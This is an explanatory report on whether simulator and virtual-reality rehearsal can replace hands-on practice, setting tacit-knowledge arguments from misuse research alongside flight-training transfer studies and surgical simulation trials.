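# Can virtual rehearsal replace hands-on practice in dangerous technical skills?

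## What are virtual rehearsal and tacit knowledge, and why does misuse research care about them?

Virtual rehearsal means practising a task in a simulator, a virtual laboratory or virtual reality before, or instead of, doing it for real. Pilots rehearse in mock cockpits, surgeons on computer models of the body, welders with a dummy torch and a headset, and chemistry students in simulated laboratories. It is most attractive where mistakes have serious consequences. A student pilot can stall a simulated aircraft twenty times in an afternoon without getting hurt.

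Virtual rehearsal has the same appeal in chemical safety. In OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a working group advising the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the international treaty against those weapons, recommended training inspectors with simulated chemical sites and accidents. The group argued that trainees wearing headsets can face a contamination emergency too dangerous to stage, and can repeat it by day, at night and in bad weather. It also expected savings on travel and consumables, minus the cost of maintaining the equipment.

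If a skill is dangerous to practise, can practice on a screen replace hands-on practice? If so, flying schools could train pilots more safely, but this would worry people who study misuse, the deliberate use of technology to cause harm. They often cite skill as one of the barriers to making chemical or explosive weapons, because the work takes know-how that nobody picks up from reading. If software could supply that know-how, the barrier would be lower.

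### Tacit knowledge

The reason to doubt that virtual rehearsal can replace hands-on practice goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. He wrote about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have but find hard to put into words. In *The Tacit Dimension*, he wrote, "We can know more than we can tell."

Polanyi made the argument behind the line in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), a physics journal paper. Someone who can swim may not know how she stays afloat, or may be completely wrong about it. Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two ways of being aware of something: attending to it and relying on it. A batter attends to the ball and relies on the bat, and if he looks at the bat instead, his stroke fails. On Polanyi's account, skilled performers in general rely on many small movements and sensations while attending to what these add up to, and so cannot list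 them.

Polanyi accepted that a researcher could film a swimmer and write the movements down, and he thought such studies could help in training. But he considered them always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered every fragment must still find the knack of coordinating them. He also accepted that people teach skills, but argued that the pupil must work out by his own effort how to carry out the teacher's instructions, and that if he succeeds, he has discovered something the teacher could not tell him.

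Polanyi applied the idea to recognition as well as manual skill. Judging whether something looks right or slightly off depends on tacit knowledge, just as balancing does. A medical student can memorise the symptoms of a disease from a textbook and still be unable to recognise it in practice until she has seen patients under a teacher's guidance. People who classify insects also need years of practice.

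### The weak, somatic and communal kinds

In his first paper, in 1974, the sociologist of science Harry Collins described how scientists learned to build a new type of laser. He thought this was more like learning a language than collecting bits of information. After decades of work on tacit knowledge, he decided that he had been treating three different things as one, and he separated them in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010). James Revill and Catherine Jefferson later applied his scheme to research on biological weapons. Misuse researchers mostly use their versions of the terms, which Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) set out in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*.

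Weak tacit knowledge, which Collins calls "relational", is know-how that somebody could write down but usually has not. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his book, he describes it as tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or the expert may not realize that the newcomer doesn't know. Collins came to think that a lot of what the laser builders could only learn from one another was of this sort.

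Somatic tacit knowledge is skill held in the body, such as touch, timing and dexterity. Balancing on a bicycle is the standard example. Revill and Jefferson say its distinguishing feature is that one person can pass it to another only if the other learns by doing.

Communal tacit knowledge is know-how spread across a team or organisation, so that no one person has all of it. Jefferson and colleagues cite a study of undergraduates in iGEM, an annual student competition in biological engineering. As deadlines approached, the students in one team stopped teaching each other and kept to the procedures they already knew. One student who had meant to learn some laboratory work gave up after a few weeks and stayed with the computer modelling. The team could do the project, but probably no member could have done it alone.

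Collins's own third kind of tacit knowledge is broader than this. He calls it "collective" and means knowledge that belongs to a whole society, like the rules of a language or the sense of how other road users will behave that lets a cyclist ride in traffic. The difference matters a little because a newcomer to a laboratory usually already has this social knowledge but has none of the team's.

Most real tasks mix the three kinds of tacit knowledge. Cycling to work, for example, takes both balance and traffic sense. Collins also points out that the three feel the same to a person who lacks them, since the way to get each is to spend time with someone who has it. Because tasks mix the kinds, a question like "can people learn laboratory technique from text?" has no single answer. Good text could in principle convey the weak part of a technique, but the somatic part needs practice of some sort.

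### Transfer, fidelity and uplift

Transfer of training is the effect that practicing one task has on performance of another. If an hour in a flight simulator improves a student's next real landing, the practice has transferred. Transfer is a matter of degree, and practice on one task can also make performance of another worse, which psychologists call negative transfer. For example, a driver who moves to a country where people drive on the other side of the road may reach for the gear lever with the wrong hand. To test for transfer, someone has to watch the trainee do the real task, because a trainee whose simulator score rises may only be getting better at the simulator.

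Fidelity is how closely a simulator matches the real task. Physical fidelity concerns how the simulator looks and feels, and functional fidelity concerns how it responds to what the trainee does. Among the training tools that OPCW surveyed, one adds physical fidelity by building the virtual reality headset into a real protective face mask. Another has functional fidelity because its simulated witnesses give wrong answers when an inspector interviews them in an aggressive tone. It would still have functional fidelity if the witnesses looked like cartoons.

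A very exact copy can still leave out what a skill depends on. Polanyi gives an example, though he was writing about faces, not simulators. Investigators showed the physicist Klaus Fuchs photographs of a man suspected of being his accomplice, and Fuchs hesitated. He recognised the man only after seeing a film of him walking.

In this report, uplift means how much better people do with an AI system than with other resources, usually the internet. A beginner with a chatbot will probably do better than a beginner with nothing, but almost everyone has other resources, so a study whose comparison group has none will overstate what the AI added.

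Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for experiments of this type, compares four usages. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) has used the term for studies of how bad actors might use AI to carry out harmful tasks. Anthropic uses it in a similar way to the institute but doesn't give a method for measuring it. OpenAI has rarely used the word, and has meant by it the change in performance from one version of a model to the next, which doesn't involve human performance. The paper also warns that "uplift" sounds like an improvement, although the measured effect of giving people AI can be zero or negative.

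*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further, calling uplift "not well defined" and arguing that a good study should describe how AI changes the way people work, not only whether it helps them. That seems right for research, but it is awkward for a company or government that has to decide whether to release a model. Two studies that both report "uplift" may also have measured quite different things.

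### Why misuse researchers care

The argument linking tacit knowledge to misuse is that information is easy to get but skill is not, so unskilled people are held back even when they have full instructions. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, gives a careful version in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She writes about biology, but most of her argument would apply to any practical craft.

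Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a written procedure is an incomplete record of what its writers know, since it holds only what they could express in words or formulas. It also describes work in one particular place. Equipment, materials and even the water differ elsewhere, so other people need skill to adapt it. A beginner who receives a wrong instruction, from a website or from an AI, cannot tell that it is wrong. She concludes that AI tools may help experts diagnose problems, but that everyone still has to do the hands-on work. A decade earlier, Jefferson and colleagues had complained that policy debates focused on access to materials and data and overlooked the skills needed to use them.

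The OPCW's advisers list tacit knowledge first among the historical constraints on illicit chemical work, along with access to materials, equipment and supply chains. They also judge that AI can now lower the technical barriers to planning such work. Skill is therefore one of several obstacles, and a tool that makes planning easier does not by itself remove the others.

The argument that tacit knowledge limits misuse is weakest where it assumes that skills that are hard to explain are also hard to acquire. Hardly anyone can explain how to balance on a bicycle, yet most children learn to do it. Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They argue that the kinds of tacit knowledge explain why know-how is difficult to convey, but do not settle how long a beginner needs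 to pick it up. Weak tacit knowledge is also vulnerable as a barrier because it stops being tacit once somebody writes it down. Revill and Jefferson found that information and communications technology had already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge, although they still thought that security debates gave it too little weight. Analysts still dispute how strong the barrier is in practice, and some think it matters less in chemistry than in biology.

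### Rehearsal, advice and automation

People who say AI might get around the skill barrier can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. Flying illustrates the differences.

A student who spends ten hours in a simulator before she touches an aircraft is rehearsing. She won't have the simulator during the real task, so she has to rely on the manual and perceptual skills she gained from it. This is the case where transfer and fidelity matter.

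A beginner flying a real plane while an instructor talks to him over the radio is getting advice. He is practising on the real thing, with real consequences, and the instructor guides him as he works. A chatbot that answers questions from someone working at a laboratory bench also gives advice. Advice is well suited to weak tacit knowledge, the kind an expert could have put into words. It can't do the physical work for the learner, but it might help him learn faster from his own mistakes. Only a trial can show whether it does.

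The third case is the autopilot, where a machine does the task and the person need not learn it. Some laboratories already work this way. Customers of cloud laboratories send instructions over the internet, and the provider's largely automated equipment carries them out. In "self-driving" laboratories, the software also chooses the next experiment. OPCW's advisers expect such systems to reduce reliance on tacit expertise, though they find that the systems are still mostly in advanced research settings. Scientists at a workshop that Jefferson and colleagues held in 2014 were more cautious. They said that standard parts and machines had made some stages of engineering less dependent on craft, but that members of the public still cannot build an aircraft even though aircraft consist of standard parts.

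One way to tell the three apart is to take the technology away and see what the person can do. The student from the simulator can still fly, to the extent that her practice transferred. The man with the radio may have learned something or may only have followed orders. The passenger behind the autopilot has gained no skill. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* raises a related problem: AI can change the nature of the task, so scores may rise without any gain in the human ability being measured. This is a serious defect in education, but the lack of learning is less reassuring when the concern is misuse, because someone who means harm needs the result and may not care whether he has learned anything.

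The distinction also affects which findings are relevant to which fear. Decades of research on simulators concern rehearsal. Trials that give beginners a chatbot in a real laboratory test advice, so their results cannot show whether practice on a screen would have helped. With automation, much depends on who can get access to the machines, so OPCW's advisers discuss safeguards such as identity checks and controls on the jobs that customers submit. These would do nothing about a simulator. Software that plans or predicts chemistry on a computer is a form of advice until somebody connects it to a machine that can act on its output, because it gives its user information but no practice. It is easy to mistake for rehearsal because it also replaces something physical with something on a screen.

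## How is carry-over from simulator to real task measured, and what did flight training find?

Flying schools have used ground trainers since before the Second World War, and they log every hour a student flies. Researchers can use those logs to work out how much an hour of rehearsal helps, which is harder to do for most other skills. The earliest trainers were crude. *Synthetic Flight Training Revisited* (Williges, Roscoe and Williges, 1972) describes student pilots at the end of the First World War learning the controls by driving short-winged aeroplanes that could not take off up and down a large field. By 1949, Williams and Flexman were arguing that schools should judge a trainer by its training efficiency, and psychologists spent the next decades working out how to measure it.

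### The transfer experiment

In the standard experiment, one group of learners practises on the simulator before moving to the real task, while a control group learns on the real thing from the start. Instructors take both groups to the same standard, such as a pass in a flight test, and count the real hours that each group needed. (They can also count attempts or errors.) Suppose the control group needs $Y_c$ real hours, the simulator group needs $Y_x$, and the simulator group has already spent $X$ hours in the simulator. Payne (1982), in *Conducting Studies of Transfer of Learning*, a guide for US Air Force researchers, gives two ways to express the difference:

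$$\text{percent transfer} = \frac{Y_c - Y_x}{Y_c} \times 100$$

$$\text{transfer effectiveness ratio} = \frac{Y_c - Y_x}{X}$$

In Payne's example, the control group needs 10 hours in the aircraft, and the simulator group needs 5 after spending 5 in the simulator. Percent transfer is 50, and the ratio is 1.0 because each simulator hour saved one hour of flying. If the simulator group had needed 50 simulator hours to save the same 5 hours of flying, percent transfer would still be 50, but the ratio would be 0.1. With negative transfer, the simulator group needs more aircraft time than the control group, and both figures fall below zero.

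A flying school mostly cares about the ratio, which it can compare with the relative cost of the simulator and the aircraft. Percent transfer is more relevant to whether virtual rehearsal can replace hands-on practice, because a simulator with a ratio of 1.0 could still leave students with most of their flying to do.

Payne thought these experiments were easy to spoil. He advised researchers to have the same instructor teach in the simulator and the aircraft, spread instructors evenly across the groups, let no time pass between the simulator and the first flight, and do no teaching during measurement. He wanted an estimate close to the most transfer a study could show. That makes sense for finding out what a device can do, but a school that follows none of this advice should expect a smaller benefit than the published one.

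### Each extra hour saves less

Kingsley Povenmire and Stanley Roscoe, at the University of Illinois, introduced the ratio in 1971, when they published the results of a 1969 trial. Some of their students learning to fly the Piper Cherokee, a light aircraft, had 11 hours of instruction in a ground trainer as part of the course. Students who used an old model, the AN-T-18, reached the same level as the control group with 9 fewer hours of flying, a ratio of 9/11, or 0.8. Those who used a newer model, the GAT-1, saved 11 hours, a ratio of 1.0. The control group needed about 45 hours in the air, so even the better trainer replaced only about a quarter of the flying. Povenmire and Roscoe concluded that trainer time could count hour for hour towards the experience required for a private pilot's licence, up to 11 hours or possibly more.

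An average over 11 hours doesn't show whether the eleventh hour saved as much flight time as the first, and Roscoe expected it to save less. Povenmire and Roscoe tested this in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer* (1972). They randomly assigned beginners to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in the GAT-1 alongside their flying lessons, and recorded how many hours each student needed in the Cherokee to pass the final flight check.

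| Hours in the trainer | Students who passed | Average hours in the aircraft | Flying hours saved | Ratio over all trainer hours | Ratio for the added hours only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 45.4 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 13 | 40.3 | 5.2 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 9 | 38.6 | 6.8 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 10 | 37.9 | 7.5 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The last column is the one Roscoe cared about. Going from three trainer hours to seven saved another 1.6 hours in the air, or 0.41 for each added hour, and going from seven to eleven saved only 0.7. The first three trainer hours saved more than three hours in the air, which would be surprising if a trainer were just a poor copy of an aircraft. A likely reason is that an instructor on the ground can stop after a mistake and have the student repeat the manoeuvre at once, an advantage that Williges and colleagues stress.

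Povenmire and Roscoe used the added-hours figure to decide when to stop training in the simulator. An hour in the trainer cost $16 with an instructor and an hour in the Cherokee cost $22, so another trainer hour was worth buying only if it saved at least 16/22, or 0.73, of an hour in the air. The saving fell below that level between the fourth and fifth hours. A school that looked only at the overall ratio would have kept students in the trainer too long, because at seven hours that ratio was still close to one.

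When the real task is dangerous, avoiding one real attempt may justify many hours in a simulator. But the savings in real practice still level off as simulator time increases. After 11 hours in the trainer, students still needed about 38 hours in the aircraft, only 16 per cent less than the control group. This was partly because the course took about 25 flying hours to introduce everything in the test, however quickly a student learned.

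These figures come from small groups. The differences between groups in time to pass the flight check were too large to put down to chance. Povenmire and Roscoe also used a more objective measure, an estimate of when each student's graded flights first reached the passing level. The average savings on this measure were almost the same, but students varied so much that differences of that size would arise by chance about three times in ten. The savings also include only students who passed, and 13 of 14 passed in the three-hour group against 10 of 17 in the eleven-hour group. Chance could easily explain that gap too, but the table leaves open the possibility that spending longer on the ground hurt the weaker students.

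In 1969, 11 hours in the same trainer, the GAT-1, had saved 11 hours of flying. In the second trial they saved only 7.2, on a more objective measure. Povenmire and Roscoe accepted that the drop could be due to chance, but they suspected other causes. In 1969 the machines were new and the instructors liked them. By the second trial the machines often broke down and the instructors had less patience with them. The second trial also ran through a fine autumn, so the instructors flew while the weather was good and saved the trainer for bad days, when students had already learned much of what it could teach. A transfer ratio therefore depends on how people use the device as well as on the device itself.

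### What later studies found

Most later studies point the same way. In 1990 the US Navy's training research centre published a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) by Jacobs, Prince, Hays and Salas. They found 247 documents on simulators in pilot training, but only 26 experiments gave enough data to use. Nineteen of these concerned jets. According to *Simulation-Based Training*, an overview in the trade magazine Chief Learning Officer, more than 90 per cent of the jet comparisons favoured combined simulator and aircraft training over aircraft training alone. The seven helicopter experiments were too few to support firm conclusions. The jet result is consistent, but it concerns simulators as a supplement to real flying.

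Macchiarella, Arban and Doherty (2006), in *Transfer of Training from Flight Training Devices to Flight for Ab-Initio Pilots*, went further towards replacing flight time. They followed 38 beginners at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University for 18 months. The control group did all its training in a Cessna. The other students took a course approved for the study by the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and spent 60 per cent of their hours in a ground device and about 28 hours in the aircraft. The device was much more elaborate than the GAT-1. It was built into the front of a real Cessna cockpit, with a 220-degree outside view and vents that blew air on the pilot. Students had to perform each task to the official standard in the device before trying it in the air.

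Macchiarella and colleagues counted attempts at each of 34 tasks rather than hours, and found that simulator practice significantly reduced the attempts needed in the aircraft on most of them. On the preflight inspection, for example, the simulator group averaged 1.4 attempts and the control group 3.6. The instructors who judged the attempts also taught the students, so they knew who had used the simulator, which may have influenced some of their decisions. The researchers also cite an earlier trial by Stewart, Dohme and Nullmeyer (2000), in which ten beginners practised eight manoeuvres in a fairly basic simulator. Overall, each simulator attempt saved about 0.55 of an attempt in the aircraft.

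Cheap devices help too, at least at the start. In *Effectiveness of PC-Based Flight Simulation* (1994), 30 students with no flying experience practised a manoeuvre on an ordinary personal computer, while 30 others went straight to the aircraft. The computer group flew the manoeuvre significantly better. The trial covered only one task, so it doesn't show how many hours the computer would save over a whole course. In *Transfer of Training Effectiveness of Personal Computer-Based Aviation Training Devices* (1997), Taylor, Lintern and colleagues measured the flight time saved for pilots learning to fly on instruments and found that the savings varied.

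Rantanen and Talleur, in *Incremental transfer and cost effectiveness of groundbased flight trainers*, reviewed 19 transfer studies spanning 56 years and found it hard to draw clear conclusions about how best to use flight simulators. They also found that training in a simulator with no outside view becomes less cost-effective after about ten hours, which fits Roscoe's curve.

### Motion, and tests that never leave the ground

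Researchers have argued for decades about whether flight simulators need to move. A simulator that stays still seems to leave out an important part of flying, and most pilots would probably expect it to teach less. Moving platforms also add a lot to the price of a simulator.

In a 2012 meta-analysis, De Winter, Dodou and Mulder pooled 24 results from experiments between 1963 and 2011. Their main conclusion, quoted in AVweb's article *Simulator Training*, was that there is "no evidence that simulator motion improves flight performance in real aircraft". But motion seemed to matter for people new to flying when they were learning to correct for outside disturbances, such as a sudden change of wind, and for people learning to fly unstable vehicles such as helicopters.

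*Flight Simulator Motion Literature Pertinent to Airline-Pilot Recurrent Training and Evaluation*, a review by Bürki-Cohen, Sparko and Bellman for the US Department of Transportation, reports the benefit of simulator motion as d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. The review treats a d of up to 0.3 as small and one above 0.8 as large. For experienced pilots the benefit was –0.01, effectively zero. It was 0.07 for ordinary manoeuvres in aeroplanes, 0.84 for correcting disturbances and 0.86 for helicopters.

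They also found a gap between aircraft and simulator tests that matters well beyond the question of motion. When researchers tested pilots in a real aircraft, the benefit of having trained with motion was 0.10, which was not significant. When they tested pilots in a simulator with the same motion as in training, it was 1.19. Experiments that use a simulator instead of an aircraft for the final test are called "quasi-transfer" experiments. They are popular because they are cheaper and let researchers hold the weather constant and stage emergencies that would be dangerous in the air. Neal, Fussell and Hampton (2020), in *Research Recommendations from the Airplane Simulation Transfer Literature*, found 26 experiments on aeroplane simulators from 2004 onwards, 16 of which did not use an aircraft for the final test.

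The gap has two possible explanations. Testing in a simulator may exaggerate the benefit, because trainees have practised exactly the movements being tested. Testing in an aircraft may hide a real benefit, because weather and other chance events make scores vary more, which makes d smaller. The data don't show which explanation is right, so the motion result is better read as a lack of evidence for a benefit in the air than as proof that there is none.

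*Enhancing Pilot 'Mission' Projection Through a Virtual Reality Flight Simulator* (2026), a preprint, compared two groups of students flying a simulated leg alongside a runway on a desktop simulator. The 24 who had first practised the leg in a virtual reality headset kept within the official limits for 52 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the 17 who had not. Because the test took place on the ground, it is weak evidence of carry-over to real flight. Both simulators ran the same software with the same joystick and pedals, so the headset group may only have been more used to those. The preprint's abstract also describes an instrument approach, whereas its methods section describes a visual leg.

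The US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center ran four experiments on motion, all of which used a simulator for the final test. Bürki-Cohen worked on these, so her review is partly a defence of them. In the first three, one group of airline pilots trained with motion and another without it, then both flew with it. The tasks, such as handling an engine failure during take-off, should have shown any need for motion. In the second experiment, pilots with motion reacted to the failure about 0.4 seconds faster at their first evaluation. The difference disappeared once both groups had motion, which suggests that pilots could use the cue without having practised with it. Few pilots noticed when the motion was off. AVweb mentions a 1976 experiment in which researchers reversed the direction of the simulator's banking at random, and none of the participants noticed anything unusual, even when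 asked.

### Where regulators accept the simulator

In the United States, the FAA decides which devices qualify as simulators, which skills schools may teach in them, and how many simulator hours can replace flight hours. Neal and colleagues explain that the rules are in Parts 60, 61 and 141 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The FAA gives credit for a particular device, task and type of pilot, up to a limit, rather than judging whether simulator time in general is as good as flying.

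Simulator training counts most toward type ratings, the qualifications that airline pilots need for each model of large aircraft. In 1969 Trans World Airlines and American Airlines both ran studies in which experienced pilots reached the standard for a type rating entirely in a simulator. Williges and colleagues report that the pilots' performance in the simulator accurately predicted their performance in the aircraft, and they thought the results would justify a change in the FAA's certification rules. Airlines were already giving nearly all their pilots' check flights in simulators. By 2026, according to the virtual reality preprint, airlines had largely moved initial type-rating training out of the aircraft. In private flying, by contrast, simulators mostly prepare students for lessons that still take place in the air.

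Regulators also require the top simulators to have a platform that moves in all six directions, and some experts think even recurrent checks on experienced pilots need one. Ian Strachan, of the Royal Aeronautical Society, called the opposite view "arrogant", because experienced pilots have accidents too. Bürki-Cohen and colleagues reply that experienced pilots are the group for whom the pooled studies found no benefit. If they are right, the requirement is stricter than the evidence supports, and it makes training more expensive for small airlines. The international criteria have moved some way towards matching devices to tasks. The third edition of the manual from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, starts from what a pilot has to learn and lists the features a simulator needs for each task.

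Regulators have often not accepted low-cost simulators as a substitute for flight practice. *Effectiveness of a Computer-Based Helicopter Trainer for Initial Hover Training* explains that regulatory standards leave out desktop trainers for this purpose because nobody has proved that these devices can replace or supplement actual flying hours.

Passing a check in a simulator also isn't always a reliable sign of how a pilot will fly. Neal and colleagues describe a trial by Taylor, Talleur, Rantanen and Emanuel (2004), in which 75 pilots took an instrument-flying check on a desktop device, on a larger training device or in an aeroplane, then a second check in an aeroplane. The groups did not differ significantly, but a pilot's result on the first check didn't predict the result on the second. This is at odds with what the airlines found in 1969, perhaps because airline pilots had much better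 simulators, and perhaps because a single check is a noisy measure wherever a pilot takes it.

### Do instruments and experience explain it?

One explanation for the success of type-rating simulators is that airline pilots already know how to fly and rely largely on instruments. If that's right, the airlines' result is weak evidence of how well a simulator would teach a beginner a task learned by feel.

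The point about instruments has some merit. When pilots can't see outside, their bodies mislead them. In a long, gentle turn the inner ear stops registering the movement, and when the pilot levels the wings, he feels a turn in the opposite direction. Instructors therefore teach pilots to trust the instruments and ignore the sensation, so a simulator that leaves it out lacks little that the pilot should be using. Steurs, Mulder and van Paassen (2004) compared how pilots handled a small jet and its simulator with the view outside covered. The pilots used the controls in nearly the same way in both, even with the simulator's motion off. But only one pilot flew both, and the researchers suspected that the task was too easy to show a difference.

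Transfer doesn't seem to require reading instruments, though. According to Macchiarella and colleagues, Rantanen and Talleur found few differences between studies of instrument tasks and studies of tasks pilots do by looking outside. The beginners in the 60 per cent course also did much of their flying by eye, and most of their tasks transferred.

Existing skill looks more important, but for replacing practice in the aircraft rather than for transfer itself. Complete beginners in Illinois got the largest savings per hour of any group, so a learner doesn't need prior skill to benefit, but all of them still trained in the aircraft. The pilots who qualified without it were already experts who had learned the feel of an aircraft in thousands of earlier landings. They needed the simulator mainly to learn the procedures and handling of a new model. Williges and colleagues say that a simulator can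 also reduce negative transfer when a familiar-looking cockpit calls for a different response. The motion results are consistent with this, as the people who seemed to need motion had no flying experience. By this reasoning, somebody who has never worked in a laboratory is more like the student pilot than the airline captain.

The airline studies can't separate the two explanations, because the pilots had both advantages, as well as expensive simulators. To separate them, researchers would have to train beginners on an instrument task and experts on a task they do by feel, both entirely on the ground, and then test both groups in the air. Experts' prior skill also covers only what they have practised. De Winter and colleagues point out that airline pilots now fly mostly with the automation on. Many may have little experience of correcting a disturbance by hand, and may need motion for that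 task as much as beginners do.

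## Does simulator practice carry over to skilled work with the hands?

Pilots work mostly with controls and dials, which a simulator can copy closely. Surgeons and welders work directly on the material. Tissue stretches and bleeds, and a welder has to steer a small pool of molten metal along a joint. If rehearsal on a computer helps with this kind of work, the case for virtual rehearsal is much stronger.

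The conclusions researchers can draw from a simulator trial depend on how much real practice the simulator group gives up. In many trials, everyone gets the normal training and one group gets simulator time on top. If that group does better, the extra practice helped, but the trial doesn't show whether trainees could have skipped any real practice. In other trials, the simulator takes the place of some real practice, and if those trainees do as well as the others, it has shortened their hands-on training. To test full replacement, researchers must compare people who have used only the simulator with people who trained on the real thing, and both groups must do the real task equally well. The best-known surgical trials mostly added simulator time. Welding researchers have gone further toward testing replacement, because a failed practice weld wastes only a metal plate.

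### Trainee surgeons in real operations

Most of these surgical trials concern keyhole surgery, in which the surgeon operates with long instruments through small cuts while watching a camera image on a screen. The usual test is removing a gallbladder. Keyhole surgery probably suits computer simulation better than most handwork does, because the surgeon already looks at a screen and touches the patient only through the instruments.

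*The role of simulation in the development of technical competence*, a review of the surgical literature, describes an early double-blind trial that Seymour and colleagues published in 2002. The researchers randomly divided 16 surgical residents (doctors in specialist training), who were in their first to fourth years, into two groups. Both groups had the standard training, and one also practised on a virtual reality simulator. Each resident then operated on a real patient.

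*Translating behavioral interventions into virtual reality*, an article on medical uses of the technology, reports a trial in which doctors who trained on a simulator dissected the gallbladder 29 per cent faster than those who did not, and made about a sixth as many errors. They were also much less likely to injure the gallbladder or burn the wrong tissue. The literature review lists the difference in errors as statistically significant, but not the difference in speed. The test was highly realistic. But the participants already had hospital experience, and the simulator group also received all its ordinary training, so the trial shows only that adding a simulator helps.

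A trial by Grantcharov and colleagues (2004), in the same review, tested 20 surgical trainees who had graduated a median of seven years earlier. Each operated on a patient before the simulator training, to give a baseline, and again afterward. The simulator group improved significantly in speed, errors and economy of movement. These trainees had handled living tissue before they used the simulator.

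A Danish trial by Larsen and colleagues, published in the BMJ in 2009, came closer to measuring how much real practice a simulator can replace. It enrolled 24 junior doctors in gynaecology with little experience of keyhole surgery. Some practised removing a fallopian tube on a simulator until they reached a set standard, while the rest had only their usual training. After three dropped out, 11 simulator-trained doctors and 10 others each did the operation on a patient. Assessors scored recordings of the operations without knowing which group each doctor was in. The median score was 33 for the simulator group and 23 for the others. The simulator group took a median of 12 minutes to operate, compared with 24 minutes for the others.

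Larsen and colleagues compared these scores with those of more experienced doctors. The simulator group performed like people who had done 20 to 50 keyhole operations, and the control group like people who had done fewer than five. The simulator probably saved each trainee fewer real operations than this comparison suggests, because a doctor who has done fifty has also dealt with unusual anatomy and things going wrong, which one short and fairly routine operation is unlikely to test. But the trainees were tested on patients, so the result is hard to dismiss as their getting used to a simulator.

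### What the pooled studies add

Cook, Hatala and colleagues (2011), in *Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education*, pooled 609 studies with 35,226 trainees, including doctors, nurses, dentists and vets. They compared simulation with no intervention and reported separate results for three things that researchers often treat as one: skill in a training setting, behaviour with real patients, and what happened to the patients. The effect sizes below are essentially the same measure as the d in the research on simulator motion, and 0.8 is again the threshold for a large effect.

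| What the studies measured | Number of studies | Effect in all studies | Effect in randomised trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in a training setting | 210 | 1.14 | 0.75 |
| Technique in a training setting | 426 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| Quality of the finished work in a training setting | 54 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| Speed with real patients | 20 | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| Technique and other behaviour with real patients | 50 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
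| Results for the patients | 32 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

Across all the studies, the benefit seems to shrink as the test gets closer to the patient, but in the randomised trials, trainees' speed and technique benefited about as much with real patients as in training. In research on motion in flight simulators, by contrast, a large benefit in the simulator almost vanished in the aircraft. Among the medical results, only the benefit to patients' outcomes is clearly smaller, perhaps because outcomes also depend on the illness and on senior staff who step in when a trainee struggles. The comparison between rows is rough because they come from different studies, and only 13 randomised trials measured speed with patients.

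This meta-analysis provides limited evidence about virtual rehearsal for two reasons. First, Cook and colleagues defined simulation broadly, to include mannequins, plastic models, live animals and human cadavers as well as virtual reality. Most people would call practising on a cadaver hands-on practice, because it involves cutting real tissue. Second, the researchers hoped to compare simulators by fidelity, but could not find a way to rate it reliably.

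Comparing simulators with no intervention also makes them look good. Two-thirds of the studies had no control group and tested the same people before and after, so some of the gain may have come from whatever else the trainees were learning. Only 4 per cent of the outcomes failed to show a benefit. Cook and colleagues doubted that the field needed more studies comparing simulation with no intervention, and thought researchers should work on when and how to use simulation. These studies did not compare simulators with the same number of hours of real practice, which is the comparison needed to judge whether simulators can replace it.

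Most of the skill tests used the same simulator as the training. Only 17 per cent of the speed measures, 14 per cent of the technique measures and 28 per cent of the measures of finished work came from a different simulator.

Carry-over also seems fairly narrow. Seven studies found that simulator training made technique worse, and two of these trained people for one operation and tested them on another. In a 2018 trial by Yang and colleagues, which appears in *The role of digital teaching methods in supporting practical skills training*, one group trained on removing an appendix and then a gallbladder, and another trained in the reverse order. The group that did the appendix first moved their instruments more efficiently when removing the gallbladder, but they were not significantly faster or safer. This test was also done on a simulator, so it did not measure carry-over to real surgery.

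### Newer trials often stop short of the patient

Reviews since 2024 mostly agree that simulators help. *Translating behavioral interventions into virtual reality* summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 18 randomised trials in robotic surgery, which found that virtual practice raised performance scores by 1.04 compared with no additional training. But it was only about as good as "dry-lab" practice, in which trainees use real instruments on lifeless models.

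*Effectiveness and implementation of simulation training in obstetric and gynecological surgery education*, a meta-analysis of 27 studies, has a similar result. Trainees who used simulators scored 0.82 higher on skills tests than those who had conventional instruction. The effect was 0.89 for advanced virtual reality simulators and 0.71 for box trainers, simple boxes in which trainees handle physical objects with real instruments, but the difference was not significant. A surgical department could reasonably buy the cheap box on this evidence. The result is also a reason to doubt that virtual reality has any special benefit, because trainees using the box already work with their hands on real objects.

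Tests on animal tissue have been less encouraging. Ohtake, Makiyama and colleagues (2021), in *Training on a virtual reality laparoscopic simulator improves performance*, had 12 urology residents remove a kidney from a pig, some of them after simulator practice. The groups differed significantly in efficiency, but not in operating time, autonomy, use of both hands, depth perception or handling of tissue. The paper's title therefore suggests a broader improvement than its results show, although a trial with 12 people would miss most moderate benefits.

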